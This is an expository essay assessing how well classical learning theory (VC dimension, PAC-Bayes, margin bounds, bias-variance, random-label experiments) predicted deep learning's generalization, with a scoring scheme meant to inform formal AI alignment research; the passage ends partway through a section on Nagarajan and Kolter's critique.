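# What the track record of learning theory implies for formal alignment research

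## What learning theory promises and how to score its record

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when, and how well, a system trained on examples performs on new ones. The system might be a spam filter fitted to a few thousand emails, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) fitted to photographs. Its builders can see how it does on the examples they have and would like to know how it will do on others. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found one of the theory's central results in 1970. The classical part of the theory, meaning the results in place by about 2012, predates the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Anyone can therefore check the classical theory against how these later networks perform.

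AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Part of this work is mathematics written before the systems it concerns are built, and learning theory is a natural but mixed precedent for it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count rigorous foundations for AI safety among the goals of the theory they hope for, but concede that theory so far plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

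### Training error, test error and the gap

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when that example comes from the same source (or "distribution") as the training data. Computing the true error exactly requires knowing that distribution, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, the share of mistakes on examples they held back from training. The generalization gap is the difference between the true error and the training error.

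*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes, for example, an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters. It learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Trained without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, it correctly labeled every training image and 85.75 percent of the test images. Its training error was therefore zero and its test error 14.25 percent, a gap of 14.25 percentage points.

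A test set already measures the true error rather well. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) argues this from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If the model was chosen without looking at the test set, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true error exceeds the test error by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$, where $m$ is the number of test examples. For 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 1.2 percentage points.

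Theory has to offer something beyond this. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) want it to provide an upper limit on the error of the model the learner returns, the number of examples needed to do nearly as well as the best model in a given class, and advice on how to learn in the first place. They accept that held-out data can provide the first, and they suggest that the advice may be the most useful part. A test set measures the error of a finished model, so it gives no reason to prefer one untried design to another.

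The mathematical difficulty is that training picks the model after seeing the data. If 1,000 people each call ten coin tosses, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the odds are better than even that somebody will. That person's perfect record doesn't help predict whether they will call the eleventh toss correctly. Training error is misleading in the same way, because the model was chosen for how well it fits the training data. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover this case because it requires a model fixed in advance, as *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) points out.

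The usual solution is uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for every model in a class at once, so it doesn't matter which one training picks. With 1,000 candidate rules and 50,000 examples, there is at least a 95 percent probability that all 1,000 rules have training errors within about one percentage point of their true errors. Uniform convergence is a pessimistic requirement, because a single model with low training error and high true error is enough to lose the guarantee for the whole class, even if no sensible training procedure would return that model.

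### Three ways to measure what a learner could have done

A uniform guarantee has to depend on how rich the class of models is, because a richer class contains more models that could fit the data by chance. Theorists call this richness the class's capacity.

The best-known measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that the class can give them every possible yes-or-no labeling. Rules that answer yes inside some interval on a line and no outside it can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points yes, no, yes in order, so their VC dimension is 2. For upright rectangles in the plane it is 4. The VC dimension need not equal the number of parameters, though it does in both these examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) repeats the standard counterexample, in which rules that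 follow the sign of $\sin(ax)$ have one parameter, $a$, but infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any labeling of suitably chosen points.

A finite VC dimension makes an infinite class behave like a finite one. There are infinitely many intervals, but they produce only 500,501 of the $2^{1000}$ conceivable labelings of 1,000 points. A class of VC dimension $k$ produces at most $(eN/k)^k$ labelings of $N$ points once $N$ exceeds $k$, and the resulting limit on the gap shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{k\ln(N/k)/N}$. For networks built from simple on-off units, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most the order of $p \log p$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. A guarantee based on that bound starts to be informative only when there are about as many examples as parameters.

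Rademacher complexity measures a class on the data at hand instead of on the most favorable placement of points. To compute it, one labels the sample by coin flips, finds the model in the class that agrees best with the flips, and averages that agreement over many rounds. A class with one fixed rule matches the flips about half the time, which counts as a score of about zero. A class that can reproduce any labeling of the sample scores 1, the maximum. The limit on the gap grows in proportion to the score, and when the score is near 1 the limit is too high to be useful.

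PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on how much weight a prior gave to the model, or the spread of models, that training arrived at, rather than on the whole class. The prior is a weighting of the models fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose that one in every 1,024 models drawn from the prior fits all of 50,000 training examples, and that the learner picks at random among those that do. The learner has narrowed the choice by a factor of $2^{10}$, or ten bits, and the version of the bound in Zhao's book then limits its average true error to about 0.04 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The number of bad models in the class doesn't matter, as long as the prior gives the good ones a fair share of the weight.

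### A bound short enough to prove

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, relies on a result closely related to PAC-Bayes, with a proof that needs only two ingredients. The result covers any countable class, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Networks on a computer form such a class because each weight takes one of finitely many values.

Before looking at the data, fix a code that gives every model a name in zeros and ones, such that no name is the beginning of another. Write $b$ for the number of bits in a model's name and $n$ for the number of training examples, drawn independently. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

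$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof starts with a single model fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. We then divide $\delta$, the total allowed probability of failure, among the models, giving a model with a $b$-bit name the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-b}$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $t$ gives the right-hand side above. Models with longer names get smaller shares and therefore looser limits.

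The probability that at least one model breaks its limit is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), which is at most $\delta$ times the sum of all the $2^{-b}$. To see that the sum of the $2^{-b}$ is at most 1, suppose we toss a fair coin until the results spell out some model's name. Each name comes up with probability $2^{-b}$, and no two names can both come up, so these probabilities total at most 1. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model stays within its limit, including the one that training selects, whatever method it uses to select it.

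The proof requires the code to be chosen before anyone sees the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David raise the worry that someone could pick a code that gives a favored model a name three bits long and its rival a name 100,000 bits long. This is allowed if the choice comes first. Choosing the code after seeing the data is like naming the winner of the coin-calling contest and claiming to have backed that person all along. Wilson adds that a poorly chosen code makes the bound looser but not false.

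### The same formula with two file sizes

In practice $b$ can be the size of the file that stores the trained network. A network of 1.6 million parameters at 32 bits each, about the size of the CIFAR-10 classifier above, needs a file of 51.2 million bits. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, multiplying by $\ln 2$ gives about 35.5 million, dividing by $2n = 100{,}000$ gives 355, and the square root is about 19. The theorem therefore guarantees a gap of no more than about 1,900 percentage points, which is vacuous because the gap can never exceed 100.

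An error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so this guarantee rules out nothing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines as an upper limit on the error so high that it is trivially true. Even if each weight is stored in a single bit, the limit is still 3.3, or 330 percent.

Suppose instead that a working network can be described in 16,000 bits (two kilobytes). The same formula then gives 0.33, so if the compressed network makes mistakes on 5 percent of its training images, its true error is at most 38 percent. Random guessing on this task is wrong 90 percent of the time. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the original, so compression doesn't help if it ruins the training error. With 50,000 examples, the limit falls below 1 once the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit for each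 of the 1.6 million parameters. Whether real networks compress that far has to be tested by experiment, and researchers have since computed bounds of this kind for real networks.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show that the uncompressed figure has little to do with a network's behavior. They trained a plainer network with 1,735,178 parameters, in three layers of 512 units with no built-in structure for images. It too labeled all the training images correctly, but only 52.39 percent of the test images, again without cropping or the penalty on weights. The actual gaps between training and test accuracy are about 0.14 for the first network and 0.48 for this one, yet the limits calculated from their parameter files are nearly the same, at 19.1 and 19.6.

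### What counts as a formal alignment program

A formal alignment program seeks definitions, theorems or provable methods meant to make AI systems act as intended. Some programs study idealized agents, which are simplified (by assuming unlimited computing time, for example) so that researchers can prove things about their behavior. Others look for guarantees, as in *Formal Alignment*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong that aims to define alignment precisely enough to verify mathematically whether a proposed mechanism would achieve it. Still others try to explain the behavior of trained networks rigorously; the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its work as formalizing such explanations.

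All of them face the difficulty in the file-size example. A theorem can be correct and apply to a network that someone has trained, but still give a bound of 19.

### Five verdicts

People can easily misjudge a theory by blaming it for things it never implied or by crediting it with things they worked out once they knew the answer. Judging a theory against a particular finding requires at least five possible verdicts.

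- The theory anticipated the finding. Someone derived it beforehand, in a form that the observation could have contradicted.
- The theory was silent. It is true, but it is compatible with the finding and equally with the opposite.
- The theory misled people. They drew from it an expectation or a piece of advice, and the finding went the other way.
- The theory explained the finding afterwards. The derivation is sound, but it came when the answer was already known.
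- The theory guided practice. Engineers built or trained something differently because of it.

Each verdict applies to a theory's account of one finding, so a single theory can receive several. The verdicts can also overlap, since a theory that explained one finding after the fact may later guide practice on another. An explanation after the fact counts for less than a prediction, because a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the assumptions until they yield it. It counts for more if the same assumptions then predict something new.

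The line between a theory that is silent and one that misleads people needs the most care, because so much of the complaint against classical theory falls on it. A vacuous upper bound can still be correct, so it is not a failed prediction. The limit of 19 on the classifier's gap is correct, since the actual gap was 0.14. A network that generalizes well cannot refute an upper bound on its error, however high the bound is. Zhao similarly holds that VC theory as a whole is not wrong, only too coarse for deep learning as people practice it.

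Negative results can also be uninformative about practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if a class can label some set of $2m$ points in every possible way, then for any learner with $m$ examples there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/7, its error is at least 1/8, even though some model in the class makes no errors there. The theorem only establishes that such a distribution exists. It leaves open whether photographs or English sentences are anything like it, so it doesn't settle whether large networks will learn poorly from them.

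People went wrong when they turned the bounds into advice. A larger class of models raises the limit on the gap between training and test error, but the gap itself can be anywhere below that limit. So the classical bounds don't strictly predict that a smaller or simpler class will generalize better, although *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes them that way. A researcher who treats the bounds as advice will still keep the model small and distrust a perfect fit, and textbooks taught students to do so. Wilson quotes one by Hastie and colleagues, which warns that a model making no mistakes on its training data has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly." But the CIFAR-10 classifier had zero training error and got six test images in seven right.

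Wilson would dispute part of this scoring. Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and countable-class bounds had been available for decades, that they accommodate the behavior of large networks, and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. The mathematics supports the claim that the old theorems accommodate the facts. But a theorem that would have given a good bound if someone had found a short enough description of a trained network did not yet predict that large networks would generalize. Wilson grants that the frameworks cannot have been widely known or absorbed, and that informative bounds for large networks trained in the ordinary way became visible only later. A fair score for those bounds is that the theory explained the finding afterwards.

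## What the theorems said before deep learning succeeded

Learning theory's clearest practical successes before 2012 involved models simpler than deep networks. Boosting and support vector machines, two of the most widely used methods of the 1990s and 2000s, came from its theorems. The theory was much less useful for neural networks, and some of the advice people drew from it turned out to be wrong.

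### Two algorithms that came out of the theory

Boosting began as a question about the definition of learning. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the framework now called PAC learning, in which a learner must reach any desired accuracy, with high probability, whatever the distribution of examples. Michael Kearns and Valiant later asked whether a learner that does only slightly better than guessing could be turned into one that meets this standard. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it could, and in the mid-1990s Yoav Freund and Schapire turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AdaBoost.

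AdaBoost starts by giving every training example the same weight. In each round it trains a simple rule on the weighted examples, then raises the weight of those the rule got wrong, so they count more when the next rule is trained. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules. If each rule's weighted error is at most $1/2 - \gamma$, the training error of the vote after $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-2\gamma^2 T}$. With 1,000 examples and rules that each have a weighted error of 40 percent ($\gamma = 0.1$), this bound falls below one in a thousand after 346 rounds, so the vote classifies every training example correctly.

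This theory guided practice, but it was less useful for deciding when to stop. The capacity of the vote grows with the number of rounds, so Freund and Schapire's first bound on the generalization gap grew too, which suggested that long runs would overfit. In experiments, however, test error often kept falling well after training error had reached zero. Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee explained this in 1998 using margins, which measure how decisively the vote gets each example right. Extra rounds can widen the margins even after training error reaches zero, and the new bound depends on the margins instead of the number of rounds. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) tightened this bound. The explanation came after the experiments, and not everyone accepted it. The statistician Leo Breiman built a variant of boosting that achieved larger minimum margins but usually had higher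 test error.

A support vector machine, developed by Vapnik and colleagues in the early 1990s, separates two classes of points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest point. Flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$, so their capacity by that measure grows with the number of features used to describe each example. But if every point lies within distance $R$ of the origin and the boundary must clear them all by $\gamma$, the capacity is at most about $(R/\gamma)^2$, however large $d$ is. A designer can describe a 16-by-16-pixel image by all the products of up to four pixel values, some 186 million features, and still get a useful guarantee if the margin is wide. The features never have to be listed, because a function called a kernel computes the similarity of two images directly.

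Classical theory could already handle far more features than examples, provided that something other than the number of features limited the model's capacity. Training a support vector machine is also a convex problem (it has no suboptimal local minima), so theorists could guarantee that the computer would find the best boundary, as well as that the boundary would generalize. Simon and colleagues describe simple, convex models as the ones on which classical theory excels. Training a neural network with hidden layers (layers of units between the inputs and the output) is not a convex problem.

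### How many examples a network needs

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, asked how large a network one should fit to a given number of examples. They considered networks of threshold units, each of which outputs $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some threshold. Let the network have $W$ weights and $N$ units, and let $\epsilon$ be the error we are willing to tolerate. Suppose there are at least

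$$m = \frac{32W}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{32N}{\epsilon}$$

training examples and some choice of weights gets all but a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of them right. Then, with probability at least $1 - 8e^{-1.5W}$, the network gets all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of future examples right. The proof is a uniform convergence argument, based on a VC dimension of at most $2W\log_2(eN)$.

They also proved a partial converse for networks with one hidden layer. If a training method uses fewer than roughly $W/\epsilon$ examples, there is a distribution on which some choice of weights makes no errors, but the method has at least a 1 percent chance of returning a network with error above $\epsilon$.

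Both theorems are correct. Baum and Haussler arrived at their advice by dropping the constants and logarithms and guessing that a network needs about $W/\epsilon$ examples, or ten times as many examples as weights for 90 percent accuracy. They noted that Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of neural networks, had already suggested this rule of thumb, and that it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

AlexNet, the image classifier whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition set off the deep learning boom, had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. For an error of 10 percent, the rule gives 600 million images, 500 times as many. AlexNet's top prediction among 1,000 categories was wrong about 40 percent of the time, but even for that error rate the rule gives 150 million images. With AlexNet's 650,000 units and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the full formula gives about 370 billion.

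The comparison is a little unfair because the theorems cover threshold units and yes-or-no labels (though Baum and Haussler conjectured that similar bounds would hold for smooth units). They give a number of training examples that is enough for every distribution, and show that some distributions need nearly that many. They don't establish how many are needed for photographs in particular, so they made no prediction about AlexNet. The rule of thumb was what misled people. Even so, the worry about overfitting was reasonable. AlexNet's designers kept its 60 million parameters, but they reported substantial overfitting until they added altered copies of the training images and randomly switched off units during training.

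Practitioners had their own versions of the rule. Sarle (1997), in *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7*, a guide for an internet newsgroup, wrote that a network with at least 30 training cases per weight was unlikely to overfit much. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, reported that people typically believed a network should have fewer parameters than examples, at least for common datasets.

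But Sarle also called the rules relating weights to cases crude, and warned that they don't apply when something else limits overfitting. One example is early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data starts to rise. With early stopping, the guide recommended using lots of hidden units, with no upper limit apart from computer time and memory. So by about 2000 a careful practitioner could already read that a very large network was fine under the right conditions.

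### Large networks with small weights

In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important ...*, Bartlett (1996) gave a theoretical reason why neural networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, which had made VC bounds seem loose. Vapnik had used margins to get better bounds for linear rules, and Bartlett extended the idea to networks of smooth units.

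Suppose the weights entering each unit have absolute values that add up to at most $A$. Let the network have $l$ layers and $n$ inputs, and count a training example as clearly right only if the output is on the correct side by some fixed margin. Then, ignoring some logarithmic factors, the true error is at most the share of the $m$ training examples that are not clearly right, plus a term of order

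$$(cA)^{l(l+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number of hidden units doesn't appear. The reason is similar to why an opinion poll works. A unit with a limited total weight computes something like a scaled average of its inputs, and a modest sample of those inputs gives nearly the same average however many there are. A huge network with small weights therefore computes almost the same function as some much smaller network.

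This result explained a puzzle that practitioners had already noticed. It also gave a justification for early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which were already popular, and correctly suggested that adding units need not do harm. The journal version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998), contrasts this result with earlier ones suggesting that the number of examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

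The theorem identified a quantity that matters, but its bound was still vacuous for the kind of deep network that later succeeded. The exponent is 3 for two layers and 36 for AlexNet's eight. Even if $A$ is only 2, the first factor is then about 69 billion, ignoring the constant, and dividing by the square root of 1.2 million examples reduces it by a factor of only about a thousand.

David McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem of 1999 took another route away from counting parameters. It covers a learner that returns a probability distribution $Q$ over models instead of a single model. The limit on the gap is roughly

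$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $P$ is the prior and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ has moved from it. If $P$ and $Q$ treat the weights independently, a weight whose distribution training leaves unchanged adds nothing to this divergence, so a model can have a great many parameters and still get a small limit. In 1999 this was a possibility, and nobody had derived from it a forecast that large networks would generalize.

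### The bias–variance curve

The picture that most students learned came from statistics. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, imagined training the same kind of model many times on different samples of the same size. Write $f_D(x)$ for the prediction at the point $x$ after training on sample $D$, $\bar f(x)$ for the average of these predictions over all samples, and $g(x)$ for the best possible prediction. Then

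$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x)-g(x))^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x)-g(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big].$$

The bias-variance decomposition follows from writing $f_D - g$ as $(f_D - \bar f) + (\bar f - g)$, squaring, and averaging over samples. The cross term vanishes because $f_D - \bar f$ averages to zero. The squared bias, $(\bar f - g)^2$, is the error that remains after averaging over samples. The variance, the average of $(f_D - \bar f)^2$, measures how much the prediction depends on the particular sample.

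Geman and colleagues give an example with 100 measurements of a curve, where the noise has standard deviation 0.2. Joining the measured points with lines gives predictions with no bias at those points but a variance of 0.04, the full variance of the noise. Ignoring the data and always drawing the same curve gives zero variance, but probably a large bias. They expected networks to behave similarly, with too few hidden units causing bias and too many risking high variance.

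Textbooks turned this into a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as the model grows and then rises again. But the equation holds for any learner and has no term for model size. To get the U, we have to assume that variance keeps growing with the number of parameters and, beyond some point, grows faster than the squared bias falls. Whether that happens depends on the learner, and around 1990 physicists had already found simple cases where test error peaks and then falls again. Geman and colleagues were more careful than the textbooks. They wrote that stopping training before it fully converged might limit the variance of large networks, and that their experiments on handwritten digits gave "a somewhat more complex picture" than those on artificial data.

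*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992) argued that a learner flexible enough for tasks like vision would need a prohibitively large training set, so designers would have to build the right structure into the machine. It judged the feedforward networks of the day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning." The blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* calls these claims completely wrong in hindsight and notes that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have even less built-in structure than the image networks of 1992.

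That verdict seems slightly too harsh, because built-in structure did help in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the network designed for images did far better on test images than the plain one of similar size. Geman and colleagues were wrong about how far general-purpose networks could go with more data and computing power. On the scoring scheme, the equation counts as uninformative about large networks, and the U-shaped curve and the forecast count as misleading.

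### Experiments that went the other way

Some researchers found much of this out in the 1990s. Lawrence and colleagues trained networks with between 7,810 and 18,210 weights to recognize ten people from 50 photographs, five of each person. They used no early stopping or weight decay, and the largest network, with 364 weights per training image, made the fewest mistakes on new photographs. With only 50 test images, the experiment is weak evidence on its own.

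In a better controlled artificial task, they generated data from a random "teacher" network with 10 hidden units and trained "student" networks with 10 to 50. A student with 10 hidden units can represent the teacher exactly, so on the classical view extra units should only have hurt. With 2,000 examples, average test error was lowest at 40 units. With 200 examples, fewer than the number of parameters in any student, it was lowest at 30, and students smaller than the teacher did worse.

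Lawrence and colleagues attributed this to training being easier in larger networks. They knew that zero training error was possible. None of their student networks reached it, but the larger ones usually got closer. In keeping with the classical view, they expected the advantage of larger networks to disappear if small ones could be trained perfectly, and still thought it desirable to find solutions with as few parameters as possible.

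*Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) then tested the belief on seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a car. The experiments used 100 to 1,000 training examples and networks with 2 to 800 hidden units, the largest of which had about 100,000 parameters. With early stopping, oversized networks did worse on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. A network that was slightly too small tended to do worse than one that was far too large.

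To find out why, they saved the best networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on the pronunciation task, and compared their predictions with those of an 800-unit network at each stage of its training. The large network's predictions were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. Stopping its training early therefore gave something like a well-chosen smaller network.

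The training method also mattered. On an artificial curve-fitting problem, large networks trained by backpropagation (here, many small steps that each reduced the error a little) fitted well, while conjugate gradient, a faster method, reached a lower training error but overfitted badly. Backpropagation also typically produced smaller weights, which is consistent with Bartlett's theorem. A bound that depends only on the class of networks cannot distinguish between the two methods, because both search the same class.

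### Why a hardness proof did not stop anyone

Theorists worried about training as well as generalization. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units has any choice of weights that fits a given set of training examples. This means that a fast method for deciding it in every case would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that theorists believe have none.

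The theorem concerns the hardest training sets, and it does not establish whether photographs or speech produce such sets. It also fixes the network at three units. Baum and Haussler describe a construction that makes fitting the data easy if the network can grow. For example, in a set of 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with no more than 100 on any one plane, at most 500 points belong to the rarer class. Those can be divided into five batches of 100, with a plane through each batch and two hidden units to mark off the thin slice of space around each plane. Ten hidden units then fit all 1,000 labels, and finding the planes only requires solving linear equations. This network has memorized its data, so there is no reason to expect it to generalize, but it shows that the difficulty of fitting depends on keeping the network small.

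The teacher–student experiments fit this picture, since training had the most trouble when the student was no larger than the teacher. The hardness result therefore did not cover training the large networks that people later used. Blum and Rivest concluded only that restricting attention to simple networks is not enough to make perfect training easy, and that choosing a suitable network and input encoding is important. They left open whether the result holds for smooth units, which backpropagation needs. By the time Abrahamsen and colleagues proved a more general hardness result in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, engineers were routinely training very large networks. That paper showed that training networks to a given error is in general as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than the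 problem Blum and Rivest studied.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems forbid

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 are the most general negative results of the period. Suppose the inputs are the eight three-bit strings, and the training set gives correct labels for five of them. The other three can be labeled in eight ways. A learner's prediction for any one of the unseen strings is right under four of these labelings and wrong under the other four. Averaged over all eight labelings, every learner scores exactly 50 percent on the unseen strings, including one that predicts the opposite of any pattern it finds in the training data.

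The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any proof that a learner will generalize must assume something about the problems it will face. One method can still work well on images, text and proteins, because the theorem averages over every possible labeling with equal weight, and nearly all of those labelings look random. For 1,000 inputs, fewer than one labeling in $2^{100}$ has a description shorter than 900 bits. If real problems mostly come from that tiny fraction, a learner that favors short descriptions can do well on all of them.

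Sarle correctly took from Wolpert that generalization requires prior knowledge, but added that one can't use a method able to fit every imaginable function. That doesn't follow, because a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example can fit any labeling of distinct training points and still predict well when nearby inputs usually share a label. Prior knowledge can take the form of an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well, without excluding any function. The theorems didn't establish whether neural networks have a useful inductive bias.

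### Breiman's questions

Breiman described the central puzzle in a 1995 essay, written after refereeing papers for a leading neural network conference. He asked why heavily parameterized networks do not overfit their data, and why backpropagation does not end up in poor local minima. The first question was about the capacity bounds and the second about the difficulty of training. The theorems of the time gave only partial answers, and Bartlett's was probably the best of them.

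In 2001 Breiman broadened the complaint in an essay on two cultures in statistics. One assumes a simple model of how the data arose and tries to interpret it, while the other accepts any algorithm, however complicated, that predicts well. Breiman thought the first had too much influence and had led statisticians to develop irrelevant theory. As *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts, the statistician Brad Efron replied that this looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle," but later conceded that Breiman "turned out to be more prescient than me."

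Efron conceded that prediction algorithms had come to dominate the field. He had originally objected that they give little scientific insight, and their accuracy doesn't address that objection.

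## Experiments that tested generalization bounds

A vacuous bound on its own is weak evidence against the theory behind it, because a better proof might tighten the bound. Starting in 2016, researchers ran more informative experiments in which they varied the labels, the amount of data or the training settings, and checked whether the quantities proposed to explain the generalization gap changed with it.

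### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one of the ten categories chosen at random, then trained their networks with the same settings as before. The pictures were now unrelated to their labels, so nothing the networks learned could help on new images. The 1.6-million-parameter image classifier still fitted all 50,000 random labels, and its test accuracy was 9.78 percent, about the same as guessing. The plain three-layer network also fitted every label. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

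On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network called Inception V3 fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels without any tuning for the new task. With dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay, it still fitted 91.18 percent. In another version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, only some of the labels were random. The networks fitted both the random and the real labels, and test error rose steadily to 90 percent as the share of random labels increased.

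Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero up to a threshold and then increase linearly. The proof starts by projecting the points onto a line so that no two coincide, and putting one threshold just before each point. Each unit then affects the output only at its own point and later ones, so we can choose the weights from left to right, fitting each label without changing the output at earlier points.

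The random-label experiment shows that a bound can't explain why networks generalize well on CIFAR-10 if it holds for every source of data and depends only on the class of networks, the images and the number of examples. When the images have random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that high. Because the bound doesn't depend on the labels, it is equally high for the real ones, where the gap is 14 points, and no improvement in the proof can bring it below about 90. This argument covers bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, as long as the class includes everything the network can represent.

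Uniform stability fails for the same reason, although it describes the training method instead of the class. It measures the most that swapping one training example can change the loss on any example, across all possible training sets, so it doesn't depend on the labels either. The usual remedies for overfitting also weren't the main reason networks generalized. Without any of them, Inception V3 trained on the real ImageNet labels got 59.80 percent of test images right, compared with 77.84 percent with them and 0.1 percent for guessing.

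Random-label experiments do not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training found, such as the file-size bound. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels encodes them, which takes at least about 166,000 bits on average. The bound becomes vacuous at about 144,000 bits, so it correctly guarantees nothing here, but a network trained on real labels could still have a much shorter description. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 republication of the original paper, turns this into a general test, under which a measure that is the same for real and random labels cannot explain generalization.

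### Norms and margins

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) used the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The product of these norms limits how much a small change in the input can change the network's output. The paper compared this limit with the margin, the amount by which the score for the correct category exceeds the highest score for any other. A network with large margins and small norms makes the same predictions after small changes to its weights, so it behaves like a member of a smaller class.

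For ReLU networks, and ignoring logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level, the true error is at most the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a term of order

$$\frac{\|X\|\,R}{\gamma n}, \qquad R = \Big(\prod_i \|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_i \Big(\tfrac{\|A_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$. The norm in the numerator sums, over all units, the distance between a unit's incoming weights and the corresponding weights in a reference network $M$ chosen in advance. $\|X\|$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the $n$ inputs, so it grows like $\sqrt{n}$. For a fixed $R$, the whole term therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

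This bound passed the random-label test. When Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the margins looked similar for real and random labels. Once they divided the margins by $R$ and the size of the data, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. These normalized margins were larger for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to classify, than for CIFAR-10. But the measure was coarse, since it made CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 categories, look as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

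*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derived a similar bound with a different proof, which limits how much perturbing the weights can change the output and then applies a PAC-Bayes theorem.

Earlier work had given reason to be careful about using norms to predict generalization. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, taking the solution with the smallest norm. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 percent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

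### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, listed what a bound should do to explain generalization. It should be small, vary with width and depth as the actual generalization gap does, apply to the network that ordinary training produces, and grow with the share of random labels. No known bound met all of these criteria. Nagarajan and Kolter added that a bound should shrink at the same rate as the gap as training data increases, and tested whether existing bounds did.

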